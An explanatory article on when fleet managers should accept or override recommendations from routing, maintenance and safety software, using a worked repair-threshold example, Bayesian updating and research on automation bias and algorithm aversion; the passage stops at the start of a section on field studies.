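# Accepting or overriding algorithmic recommendations in fleet management, and who is accountable for the result

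## What do fleet algorithms recommend, and who decides whether to follow them?

A fleet is a group of vehicles that one organisation runs, such as a grocer's delivery trucks, a parcel company's vans or an airline's aircraft. Fleet management is the work of buying, fuelling, repairing, scheduling and staffing those vehicles. Software now does much of the calculation this work requires. It recommends a route, a repair or a purchase, and a person then follows the recommendation or does something else.

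That person may hold one of several jobs. The fleet manager is responsible for the cost, safety and condition of the whole fleet. The dispatcher assigns loads, vehicles and drivers, and deals with drivers through the day (at an airline, the dispatcher plans and releases a flight and the captain accepts the plan). Technicians inspect and repair the vehicles. Drivers see the road, the weather and the loading dock. All of them usually work for the carrier, the company that operates the vehicles and has the legal authority to do so. The customer and the software vendor are outside the carrier. The customer ships or receives the goods and sets the delivery times. The vendor's engineers decide what the software is designed to achieve, usually without ever seeing the truck a recommendation applies to.

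### One truck and one working day

Truck 12 is an invented example. It delivers food from a city warehouse, and its day passes through six kinds of software output.

Before dawn, a routing program sends the dispatcher a sequence of stops. The program uses the addresses, the hours when each customer accepts deliveries, the size of each order, expected travel times and the driver's legal limit on working hours. It looks for the fastest or cheapest sequence within those limits. Twenty stops can be arranged in about 2.4 quintillion ways, too many for a person or a program to check one by one. The dispatcher approves the sequence, and the driver gets it on a tablet.

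When a truck is empty, the dispatcher needs a load for the trip back. Load assignment software uses every truck's position, each driver's remaining hours, the trailer types and what each waiting load pays. It looks for the assignments with the best total result for the fleet, so one truck may get a poor load because the good one suits another truck better, which can look like a mistake to the driver. Bill Cain of Trimble, a software vendor, said on a panel covered in Truck News' *AI seen as a bionic arm for fleets to cut waste* that dispatchers and planners make hundreds of such small decisions a day.

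Telematics equipment records and transmits a truck's location, condition and driving data. A rising coolant temperature sets off a breakdown alert. Gregg Mangione of Penske Truck Leasing told Heavy Duty Trucking that his company's maintenance tools also use repair history, warranty and inspection records, and training material. At Pilot, which runs a large fleet of fuel tankers, a technician can click on a fault code, read a general account of the part, and then ask in ordinary language how soon it might fail. The reply includes a series of checks for tracing the cause. A breakdown alert is an estimate that the program derives from past failures, not an optimisation in the strict sense.

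Fuel software compares the tank level, the route, the truck's consumption and pump prices, then tells the driver where to stop and how many gallons to buy to keep the expected cost lowest. Aircraft are different because the fuel on board is also a safety margin, and carrying more of it increases consumption. The dispatcher and the captain receive a proposed fuel load. For spare parts, a program uses past demand and suppliers' delivery times to compare the cost of stocking a part, such as a water pump, with the cost of a truck standing idle without one. It then sends the parts manager a proposed order.

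The last output is a driver's score or ranking by estimated risk, which safety software calculates from hard braking, speed and camera footage. Jean-Sebastien Bouchard of Isaac Instruments, a telematics vendor, gave distracted driving, following too closely and rolling through stops as examples on the same panel that Truck News covered. The score goes to a manager, who decides whether to coach or discipline the driver, although it is the driver who knows why the truck braked hard.

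### From an estimate to an action

The coolant alert could reach the fleet manager in four forms, and the form settles how much there is to decide.

A fleet algorithm may give a prediction, such as a 5% chance that the cooling system will fail this month, and leave the manager to choose what to do. Or it may recommend an action, such as replacing the water pump tonight. A recommendation depends on costs as well as odds. Adam McElhinney, chief executive of the prediction company Uptake, says in Fleet Maintenance's *Trucking nears predictive maintenance inflection point* (2026) that a total coolant failure is extremely rare but can mean an engine replacement at $60,000 to $70,000. At the lower price, a 5% chance of failure is an expected loss of 0.05 × $60,000 = $3,000. If a new pump costs $1,000 and removes the risk, replacing it costs less than the expected loss (the 5% and the $1,000 are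 invented). Software that makes the recommendation uses the vendor's figures for these costs, which may not fit a particular fleet.

In the third form, the software acts unless someone stops it. It opens a work order and books the repair bay for six o'clock, and the manager has until three to cancel. Because not cancelling counts as approval, a manager who studied the case and agreed leaves the same record as one who never opened the message. In the fourth form, nobody reviews the action beforehand. The software books the bay and orders the pump, and the manager finds out later and can at most reverse these actions.

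Real products mix these forms. Cain described a working day in which urgent exceptions show up in red and yellow while routine items move ahead with less manual work. *What 600 Fleet Professionals Think About AI* (2026), from the maintenance software vendor Fleetio, similarly describes the company's own repair-order tool as flagging cost spikes and duplicate work for a person to review while the rest keeps moving. A person decides on the flagged orders, but the software has in effect already decided on the others, so an error in an unflagged order will go through unless someone checks it unprompted.

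Software agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, go further towards the fourth form. Heavy Duty Trucking's *AI Can Optimize a Fleet. Can It Replace Human Judgment?* reports that Werner Enterprises, a large American carrier, uses one to arrange pickup and delivery appointments. Staff used to make thousands of calls a week to do this. Now the tool telephones the customer or queries the customer's computer system. Werner's chief information officer, Daragh Moran, said the tool saved labour and also got better appointments, so trucks moved earlier and unloaded faster, but he put no figure on the gain.

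### Four outcomes, and the one nobody sees

When a person can still refuse the software's advice, they may follow it or override it, which means deciding to do something else. The advice itself may be good or bad. It is good if following it gives a better result, on average across all trucks in the same condition, than what the person would have done instead.

| | The manager follows the advice | The manager overrides it |
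|---|---|---|
| **Good advice:** the pump is worth replacing | The fleet pays for a pump and avoids the risk to the engine | The truck goes on running with a risk that was worth removing |
| **Bad advice:** a faulty sensor caused the alert | The fleet pays for a repair it did not need | The fleet keeps its money and the truck keeps working |

A manager can seldom tell which cell a decision landed in, because only the chosen option gets tried. If the technician replaces Truck 12's pump tonight, nobody learns whether the old one would have lasted, although taking it apart gives a clue. If the dispatcher changes the stop sequence, the records show only how long the new sequence took.

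Even the results people do see can mislead them. Suppose managers refuse the pump replacement on 100 trucks, each with a 5% chance of failure. On average, 95 trucks finish the month without trouble, and their managers, if they go by personal experience, will probably conclude that the software was wrong and that ignoring its alerts works. But the fleet has saved $100,000 on pumps and lost five engines at $60,000 each, which leaves it $200,000 worse off.

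Adherence is the share of recommendations that people carry out as given, and it does not measure whether they were right to override the rest. Two dispatchers may each follow 90 plans out of 100, but if one rejected ten bad plans and the other rejected ten good ones, the first is more valuable to the carrier. This is part of why the value of overrides is so hard to measure.

Researchers have named two of the errors people make with algorithmic advice. Automation bias is following the advice, or missing a problem the software did not flag, despite other available evidence that the software was wrong. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of human judgement that performs worse. Some bad outcomes involve neither error. A manager who pays for an unnecessary pump because of a faulty sensor, with no other reading to compare it with, has made a reasonable decision on bad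 information. If a technician had already reported that the coolant was fine and the manager bought the pump anyway, that would be automation bias.

### How many fleets use these tools

Independent figures for AI use in transportation are low. In early May 2026, 19.8% of American businesses, and 37% of those with 250 or more employees, had used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share for transportation was under 10% in a special set of AI questions that the Bureau asked over the winter, according to Garcia Luna's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses answered those questions, a response rate of roughly 10%. It also reports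 that businesses using AI were less likely to use it in distribution than in most other functions, and that two-thirds of them used it only to assist with tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones.

These numbers count firms, so a carrier with five trucks weighs as much as one with five thousand. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms across all industries use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment, so the share of trucks that run under such tools may well exceed the share of carriers that have them. The numbers also depend on what respondents count as AI. A carrier that has used route-planning software for fifteen years may not think of it as AI and may answer no. Vendors tend to use the term more broadly. Jason Dolence, who manages parts and warranty at the carrier Pitt Ohio, told Heavy Duty Trucking that much of what they promote as AI is "just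 updated computer programming based on identifiable patterns."

British data show the same pattern, except for one widely quoted figure. The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026. Retail Week reports that, in the June data, about 21% of wholesale and retail businesses used any, and only logistics and construction ranked lower. Mitchell (2026), in *Transport & storage firms boost AI use by 11 points*, gives 27.1% for transport and storage in the spring. That figure comes from the delivery company Parcelhero, which took the 72.9% of firms that said they were not using AI and counted all the others as users, presumably including firms that were unsure. The same method would give 32.3% for retailers, well above the roughly 21% who said in June that they used AI. A figure below 21% is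 therefore safer for British logistics.

Surveys by vendors produce higher numbers. Fleetio questioned more than 600 fleet professionals in early 2026, and about a third used AI: 5.6% broadly, 18.2% in limited workflows and 9.8% in one or two. Another 35.1% were looking into it. Fleet Advantage, a truck-leasing company, reported much higher figures, which the trade press repeated widely. Equipment Finance Advisor's *Fleet Advantage Survey Finds Generative AI Taking Hold in Private Fleets* (2026) reports that 87.1% of respondents used generative AI, the kind that writes text, for back-office work and similar tasks. The company presented the survey to more than 2,500 executives, but the article does not say how many replied. The number was probably 31, because almost all the percentages equal a whole number divided by 31. The percentages for 2025 fit a base of 21.

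On that reading, the number of respondents actively using software agents rose from four to five, even though the reported share fell from 19.0% to 16.1%. These numbers are too small to show a trend. About half the respondents collected telematics data without linking it to any AI tool, and FleetOwner's *AI execution gap* reports that 9.7%, or three people, fed it into AI models for real-time use. This result is at least plausible as a description of how fleets currently use their data.

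Vendors are selling AI agents for the tasks in Truck 12's day. In October 2026, FleetOwner's *Samsara launches AI agent platform to automate fleet operations* (2026) covered a new platform from Samsara, a large telematics vendor, that users operate mainly by voice. Five days later, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Motive Adds AI Agents for Fleet Operations* (2026) covered tools from the vendor Motive that follow up automatically on maintenance work orders and driver alerts. These launches show what carriers can buy, but not how many have bought it or how often anyone checks the agents' work.

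### What managers say about accuracy and responsibility

Fleetio's survey has the most detail on this, but Fleetio sells a product that it advertises as keeping people in charge, so its summary needs checking against its numbers. Fleetio asked respondents how much they trusted AI recommendations without human review, and 1.5% answered "completely", 9.5% "a lot", 39.5% "somewhat", 28.5% "a little" and 18.9% "not at all". Fleetio concludes that everyone outside the 1.5% wants a person to review recommendations first, but it asked only how much they trusted unreviewed recommendations, so the answers don't establish that.

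Its headline that 87% would let AI act at low-risk levels at most is also hard to reconcile with its own breakdown, in which 31.6% would allow moderate actions, such as scheduling preventive maintenance, without approval. That leaves at most 68.4% who would not. The firmest result is that only 4.1% would let software take high-impact actions, such as assigning vehicles, without a person's approval.

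Accuracy worries these managers more than liability does. Among the obstacles to adoption, accuracy and reliability drew 310 responses and trust and confidence drew 265, compared with 95 for safety and liability and 75 for governance and policy. Fleetio also reports that respondents repeatedly wanted to know who is responsible when something goes wrong, which is partly a legal question. The two worries are connected because a manager who cannot trace a bad outcome to a cause cannot easily explain the decision.

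Trade commentators disagree about whether relying too much on software or adopting it too slowly is the greater mistake. Automotive Fleet's *The Story of 2025* (2025), an opinion column, warns that organisations which let software guide their decisions give up critical thinking and accountability along with the work. Its writer would rather hire an intern than buy an AI upgrade. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that Austin Henderson, chief information officer of the carrier FirstFleet, told a 2026 industry conference that a fleet which waits for perfection will find its competitors already there. Neither offers data on how decisions turned out.

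## When should a manager expect an override to improve the outcome?

A manager should expect an override to improve the outcome when they can name something that the recommendation left out or got wrong, and that changes which option is better. For example, a driver may know that a road is closed, but if the detour adds two minutes, the original stop sequence may still be the fastest.

Software has the advantage when it has plenty of relevant data. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) analyses mathematically what happens when a manager follows an algorithm unless its output exceeds a cap the manager has set from experience. In the paper's example, pricing software tells a petrol station to charge $5.10 a gallon, and the manager, who can see a rival charging $4.80, cuts the price to $5.00. If the algorithm gets closer to the best price as its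 data grow, and the manager's cap does not improve, the cap usually adds nothing. The cap can help when the algorithm lacks knowledge of the market, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or works from corrupted data, and fleet software can have similar faults.

### Sound reasons to override

The most common sound reason for an override is probably that a person knows something relevant that the software doesn't. For example, a driver may smell coolant in the cab, or a customer may call to say that the loading dock is blocked. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which contextual information that the AI lacked improved professional radiologists' performance, while the AI's predictions, on average, did not.

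An override can also improve the outcome when the software has worked from faulty data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an American county where software gave calls about possible child abuse or neglect a risk score from 1 to 20. Because of a technical fault, some scores were calculated from wrong values, often zeros. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. They were much less consistent at catching scores that were too high. The researchers think it probably helped that staff could still read the original records and had made these decisions before the software existed. This is an argument for letting fleet technicians see the raw sensor readings and inspection notes behind an alert.

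An override may also improve the outcome when the case is unlike the data the software learned from, as with a new truck model or an unusually cold week. Chen and colleagues cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants' changes to an automated system's advice reduced profit overall but increased it for growing products with little sales history. The research project *Analyzing Human Learning and Decision-Making in Heavy-Duty Fleet Management* notes that sparse records also limit what AI can do in heavy-vehicle inspection. But novelty is a weaker reason to override than the others, because the manager may have no experience with the new truck either.

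An override can improve the outcome when the prediction is right but the software's objective omits something that matters. Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, studied engine repairs at a large American company whose trucks deliver its own consumer goods. A breakdown there can damage relations with retailers and inconvenience drivers the company wants to keep, and these costs often exceed the bill for towing, parts and labour. The company's software predicted breakdowns but did not account for costs, so technicians had to weigh those themselves. When software does recommend an action, a manager who knows that the vendor's cost figures are wrong for today's load has good grounds to override the recommendation.

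No average saving can offset a breach of a legal or safety limit. Suppose Truck 12's driver worked four hours at another depot this morning and the routing program has no record of it. If the planned route would take the driver past the legal limit on working hours, the dispatcher must reject it. The law can also remove the choice. De-Arteaga and colleagues left 19% of calls out of their analysis because legislation required an investigation whatever the score.

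### Weak reasons

A manager could cite habit, a recent memorable error or general confidence in their own judgement against any recommendation, so these reasons do not help to pick out the bad ones.

A dispatcher may always have sent Truck 12 to the north side of the city first. That habit alone is not a reason to expect an override to improve the outcome, but if it began for a reason, such as a customer with staff on the dock only before eight, that reason is worth finding and checking.

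A memorable error is usually weaker evidence against the software than it seems. If the software gave a pump a 12% chance of failing and the pump failed, the estimate may still have been right, since about one in eight such pumps should fail. Thirty failures among 100 pumps rated at 12% would be real evidence against the software, as would a single error with a known cause that is still present, such as a faulty batch of sensors.

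People find it hard to judge whether their own confidence is justified. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that when people gave AI predictions too little weight, it was mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information, rather than because they distrusted the AI. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend to give an algorithm the same weight whether or not they have useful information of their own.

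### The repair rule

For repairs, a manager can work out how strong a reason has to be. Let *p* be the probability that the truck breaks down in the coming period if nobody repairs it, *B* the cost of a breakdown and *C* the cost of a planned repair. As in the earlier water-pump example, and assuming that the repair removes the risk, the manager should repair now if the expected loss from waiting is greater than the cost of the repair:

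*p* × *B* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / *B*.

The ratio *C* / *B* is the threshold. Harris and Yellen base their model of technicians' decisions on the same comparison, but use the technician's perception of the risk in place of *p*. A technician who misjudges the risk can apply the rule correctly and still choose badly.

Suppose a planned repair to Truck 12's cooling system costs $900 and a breakdown costs $6,000. The repair has the lower expected cost only if the chance of a breakdown is above 900 / 6,000 = 15%. The software estimates a 12% chance this month, so waiting has an expected cost of 0.12 × $6,000 = $720. That is $180 less than the repair, so the truck should stay on the road.

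The threshold changes with repair and breakdown costs, even when the truck's condition stays the same. Harris and Yellen found that the direct cost of a repair was 20.6% higher after the software arrived, a period that included much of the pandemic, than in the months before. The same rise would take Truck 12's repair to about $1,085 and the threshold to about 18%. If instead the truck were carrying frozen food and a breakdown would cost $9,000, the threshold would fall to 10% and the repair would be worth buying at the original estimate. Fleet managers told Harris and Yellen that neither managers nor technicians took such variation in breakdown costs into account, which suggests that some fleets could improve their decisions without better predictions.

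### How new evidence changes the estimate

Now suppose a technician looks under the hood and finds dried coolant residue around the pump. In this example, the residue is four times as likely on a truck that is about to fail as on one that is not. Say it appears on 40% of failing trucks and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 trucks that the software rates at 12%, the numbers would be:

| | Residue | No residue | Total |
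|---|---|---|---|
| **About to fail** | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| **Not about to fail** | 88 | 792 | 880 |
| **All trucks** | 136 | 864 | 1,000 |

Of the 136 trucks with residue, 48 (roughly 35%) are about to fail. The expected cost of waiting is now roughly $2,100, well above $900, so the technician should repair the truck.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the table. It uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The starting odds are 0.12 / 0.88, or about 0.136. Multiplying them by four gives 0.545, which converts back to a probability of 0.545 / 1.545, or about 35%.

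The multiplier is the difficult part in practice. It compares how often a sign appears before a breakdown with how often it appears otherwise, and technicians may remember residue on trucks that failed better than residue on trucks that ran for another year. Good records can supply both numbers. In Harris and Yellen's data, a high-severity alert preceded 21.4% of breakdowns but appeared in only 2.3% of the truck-weeks without one, a ratio of about nine. (The true ratio is probably higher, since technicians repaired some of the flagged trucks before they could fail.)

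The estimate for Truck 12 is close enough to the threshold that any multiplier above about 1.3 makes the repair worthwhile, so the technician doesn't need a precise figure.

### Counting the same evidence twice

This update is valid only if the residue adds information the software had not already used. Suppose another technician noted the residue at yesterday's inspection, and the software used that note to produce the 12%. Without the note, the estimate would have been about 3%. Multiplying the odds by four again counts the residue twice and gives 35%. The correct figure is still 12%, so a manager who acts on 35% pays $900 to avoid an expected cost of $720.

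The mistake is easy to make because agreement between two sources feels like confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much depends on whether the sources are independent. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A patient flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, which rises to 83.1% if the other independently flags the patient too. If the AI only repeats what the doctor has already seen, the chance stays at 6.5%.

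Technicians who maintain trucks have many chances to count the same evidence twice. The alerts that Harris and Yellen studied came entirely from sensor readings and fault codes that technicians could also see. A technician who received an alert and then treated the truck's fault codes as independent support for it was making this mistake. A smell, a noise or a driver's complaint was more likely to be new information, because the software used none of them.

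The technician's evidence often overlaps only partly with the AI's. For example, a sensor may have recorded a falling coolant level, which tends to go with residue. The technician should then compare how common residue is on failing trucks and on other trucks, counting only those whose coolant level is falling. If residue is 1.2 times as common on the failing trucks, the estimate rises from 12% to about 14%, still below the threshold. Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In their model, people who ignore a moderate overlap can make worse decisions with a weak AI than with none. The model doesn't show how often this happens in workshops.

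### What the one-period rule leaves out

The rule compares only this month's costs. Repairing now also leaves the truck in better condition next month, while waiting lets the manager decide next week with more information. Harris and Yellen's fuller model adds a term for the net effect of today's repair on later costs. In the Truck 12 example, before anyone found the residue, repairing cost $180 more than waiting, so a net future benefit above $180 would reverse the decision.

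Planned services complicate the timing further. *Optimization of Predictive Maintenance Schedules under Uncertainty* (2026) combines calendar limits, expected use and estimates of remaining life in one multi-period schedule. In a small example with artificial data, this approach clearly outperformed simpler rules, including one that triggered maintenance at a fixed estimate of remaining life. The paper presents the result as a proof of concept, so it does not reliably show what a real fleet would save.

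Using workshop capacity can have a cost that does not appear on the repair bill. If Truck 12 takes the last bay tonight and delays a more urgent job, *C* should include the cost of that delay. A hypothetical delay cost of $500 would raise the cost of repair to $1,400 and the threshold to about 23%. The residue would still justify the repair at 35%, but a weaker sign might not. Harris and Yellen measured how busy each workshop was by its open work orders per truck, and treated busy workshops as more expensive.

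The estimate may also be uncertain. Suppose half of all trucks rated at 12% have a 6% chance of failure and the other half have an 18% chance. The average is still 12%, so a manager who has to decide immediately should still postpone the repair. But a test that could tell which group Truck 12 belongs to would be worth up to $90, because half the time it would save $180 by leading to a $900 repair instead of an expected loss of $1,080.

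Prediction errors do the most harm near the threshold for taking a truck off the road, where a small error can change the decision. A truck rated at 2% risk when its true risk is 5% stays on the road either way if both figures are below the threshold, so a more accurate prediction does not always produce a better decision. Xie, Abdin and Fang (2025), in *Toward Decision-Oriented Prognostics*, adjusted a prediction model to improve the maintenance decisions based on it. In a jet-engine case study, this reduced average regret, the extra cost compared with the best available decision, by up to 22%.

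### How much checking is worthwhile?

A check has value only if its result could change what the manager does. Amin and colleagues define the value of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that using it could achieve, and the example of the 1,000 trucks shows how to calculate it.

If nobody checks for residue, all 1,000 trucks keep running and 120 fail, at an average cost of $720 per truck. If technicians check every truck and repair the 136 with residue, the repairs cost $122,400 and the 72 failures among the other trucks cost $432,000. The average falls to about $554, so the check is worth up to $166 per truck. A ten-minute check costs far less than that, but a half-day inspection that shows only whether residue is present probably costs more.

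Looking for residue is useful only when the software's estimate is close enough to the threshold for the result to change the decision. With these costs, that means an estimate between about 4% and 21%. If the estimate is 2%, finding residue would raise it to only about 8%, and the truck would keep running anyway. The repair would go ahead at an estimate of 50% even if no residue were found, because the estimate would fall only to 40%.

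Higher stakes justify more checking. If both the repair and the breakdown cost ten times as much, the threshold stays at 15%, but the same inspection is worth up to $1,660. If the doubtful part is a brake, a failure could kill people, and the truck should stay in the yard until someone has examined it.

Reversible decisions need less checking. A dispatcher who tries a different stop sequence can often switch back after the first delivery. Turning down a load is harder to reverse, since another carrier may take it within minutes. A manager who delays a pump repair can reverse that decision only until the pump fails.

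Time limits how much checking a manager can do. The result must arrive before the decision is due, and a check is less worthwhile if it delays the truck. The technicians in Harris and Yellen's study typically looked after 30 to 60 trucks each, and a single truck could produce about 4,000 sensor readings a day, so investigating one alert left less time for other trucks. When time is short, the manager should choose the quickest check that could change the decision. If there is no time even for that, there is an advantage in choosing an option that is easy to reverse, such as keeping the truck on short routes near the workshop until morning.

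### Questions for a single decision

Before overriding, a manager should answer these questions:

1. What specific fact, cost or limit is the reason for the override? "I don't trust it" could apply to any recommendation.
2. Had the software already used that fact? The vendor's list of inputs and the time of the last data update should settle this.
3. Is the reason strong enough to change the decision? For a repair, this means comparing the revised probability with the threshold, using the costs for this truck and this load.
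4. What will the alternative cost, including its effect on other trucks, drivers and customers?

Accepting is a decision as well, and it calls for different checks:

1. Does the recommended action break a law or a safety limit? If it does, the manager must refuse it, and the remaining questions do not matter.
2. Are the important inputs correct and up to date?
3. Did the software's data include similar trucks working in similar conditions?
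4. Do its objective and cost figures fit today's job?
5. Has a driver, technician or customer reported anything that contradicts the recommendation, and is there time for a check that could change the decision?

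## Why do people reject good advice and follow bad advice?

Checking a recommendation takes attention, and weighing it takes a fair view of the software's mistakes and one's own, but people often lack both. Psychologists have produced automation bias and algorithm aversion in laboratory studies of ordinary students, and which error appeared depended a good deal on the situation.

### Following advice that is wrong

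In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published what is probably the best-known experiment on automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment.

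Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a set of gauges and a map. The student also had to press the right button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid announced events and told students what to do. The experimenters told students that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

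Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. Similarly, a fleet could install breakdown alerts and have fewer breakdowns in total, but still miss some faults that its technicians used to find by looking.

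Students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, so too much faith in it doesn't explain these errors. Those who said that it let them off-load responsibility for the task made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for wrong instructions. These results come from only 39 students and do not prove a cause, but they fit the idea that people can know software makes mistakes and still leave the monitoring to it.

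Skitka then tested remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. She found no benefit from adding a second person, displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction, or telling students that they must check each one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed wrong instructions 2.59 times out of six on average, instead of 3.84, but they were no better at catching events that the aid failed to announce. Adding a "please review" line to a carrier's repair recommendations would probably do little.

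### Refusing advice that is good

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied what people do after seeing an algorithm make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers and used real business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the correct answers, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw how they did, some did both, and some did neither. Each participant then chose whether to have their bonus depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

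People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on this task, and nearly twice as large in two further experiments where they ranked American states by number of air passengers. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen both the model's predictions and the human ones, although across all five experiments 83% of them had seen the model do better.

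The size of the effect varied a lot. The phi coefficient measures the association between two yes-or-no facts, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Calculated from the published test results, the coefficient for seeing both forecasters perform and rejecting the model was 0.38 in the first experiment, but only 0.12 to 0.15 in the air-passenger forecasts, where the model had its largest advantage. The tasks also differed in other ways, so it isn't certain that the larger advantage caused the weaker aversion.

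Participants judged the model's errors more harshly than their own. In the first experiment, those who had seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at about 2.5 out of 5, compared with about 3.1 among those who had not. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. A dispatcher has even less chance to make a fair comparison, because the routing program's wrong arrival times are visible every day, while the dispatcher may never have recorded their own estimates.

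The participants in these experiments had no information that the model lacked, so they had almost nothing to gain by rejecting its advice. The results therefore show how people react to an algorithm's errors, but they cannot be used to estimate what share of overrides in a fleet are mistakes.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its predictions. They asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each prediction by up to ten percentiles. In a later experiment with 816 people, the size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered. The model was chosen by 71% of people who could move its predictions by up to ten percentiles,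 68% of those who could move them by up to two, and 47% of those who could not move them at all.

People who could adjust the model's predictions did better than people who couldn't, mainly because more of them used the model. Giving people more freedom was less useful. In an experiment with 1,040 people, some could replace ten of the model's 20 predictions with their own. They were just as willing to use the model, but their predictions were no more accurate than those of people who could not change the model's predictions.

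A carrier could let dispatchers shift any delivery by ten minutes without giving a reason. This might make them more willing to use the plan, but it would also make them more comfortable with a bad one. It would not help when a bridge is closed, because the driver then needs to be able to reject the whole route.

### Why other experiments found a preference for algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the same estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the estimate came from other people, and others read that it came from an algorithm.

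The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 183 pounds, is advised that the answer is 163, and changes the guess to 173 has moved halfway to the advice, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Participants showed the same preference when they predicted the chart positions of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive.

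Differences in experimental design explain most of the conflict with the work on aversion. Logg and colleagues gave people no chance to see the algorithm fail. They also point out that in the earlier experiments, people who had not yet seen the model perform either preferred it to the human forecaster or had no clear preference. Aversion grew as people saw the model make errors, and fleet staff who use software for more than a few days all see it make errors.

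Whether people accept an algorithm's advice also depends on what they would otherwise rely on. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 88% of participants preferred an algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. A dispatcher who already has a route in mind is choosing between the software and their own judgment, while a new dispatcher with no plan is closer to choosing between the software and a colleague, and may be more willing to accept the software's advice.

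People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still use it too little. In a further test, the algorithm's advice was the average of 314 people's estimates, so participants would have done best to adopt it almost completely. They gave it a weight of about 0.34, where 1 means adopting it completely. This was more than they gave to advice from one other person, so they appreciated the algorithm by Logg and colleagues' measure.

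People may come to work with no general liking or dislike of algorithms. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that when people made a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a variety of settings, they split about evenly. After learning something about the algorithm, many people changed their minds in its favour, but many others did not.

Participants in the experiments on aversion and appreciation looked at one question at a time and had nothing else to do, whereas those in the automation bias experiments were busy with the joystick while the aid did the monitoring. One dispatcher could make both errors in a single morning, by arguing with a proposed route that is open on the screen and failing to notice that a truck with a known coolant leak has produced no alert.

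### Giving the software the same weight every time

Averaging a dispatcher's estimate with the software's is sensible when the two are about equally good, but the dispatcher's may be much better one day and worse the next. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong had people forecast demand for products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's using weights that barely changed from one forecast to the next, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

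An invented example shows why people reject good advice and follow bad advice. Truck 12 makes a daily delivery that takes 40 minutes on nine days out of ten. On the other days, the loading dock is blocked and the delivery takes 90 minutes. The software always predicts 40. The dispatcher usually guesses 50, but when the dock is blocked, the customer phones ahead and the dispatcher correctly expects 90.

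| How the dispatcher estimates the time | Ordinary day | Blocked dock | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uses the software's figure** | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 5 minutes |
| **Uses their own figure** | 50 minutes | 90 minutes | 9 minutes |
| **Averages the two equally** | 45 minutes | 65 minutes | 7 minutes |
| **Uses the software's figure unless the customer phones** | 40 minutes | 90 minutes | 0 minutes |

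The dispatcher who averages their own estimate with the software's does worse than the software alone. On ordinary days they add an error the software didn't make, and on the tenth day they use only half of what they learned from the phone call. No other fixed weight beats the software in this example either, because moving closer to the dispatcher's estimate adds more error over the nine ordinary days than it removes on the tenth. Real estimates are never this exact, but a fixed weight will waste information whenever the dispatcher has valuable private information in some cases and none in others.

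### Old rules of thumb at work

The laboratory experiments used strangers and small bonuses. Field studies involve people with years in the job and habits that predate the software, and those habits explain much of why they reject good advice and follow bad advice.

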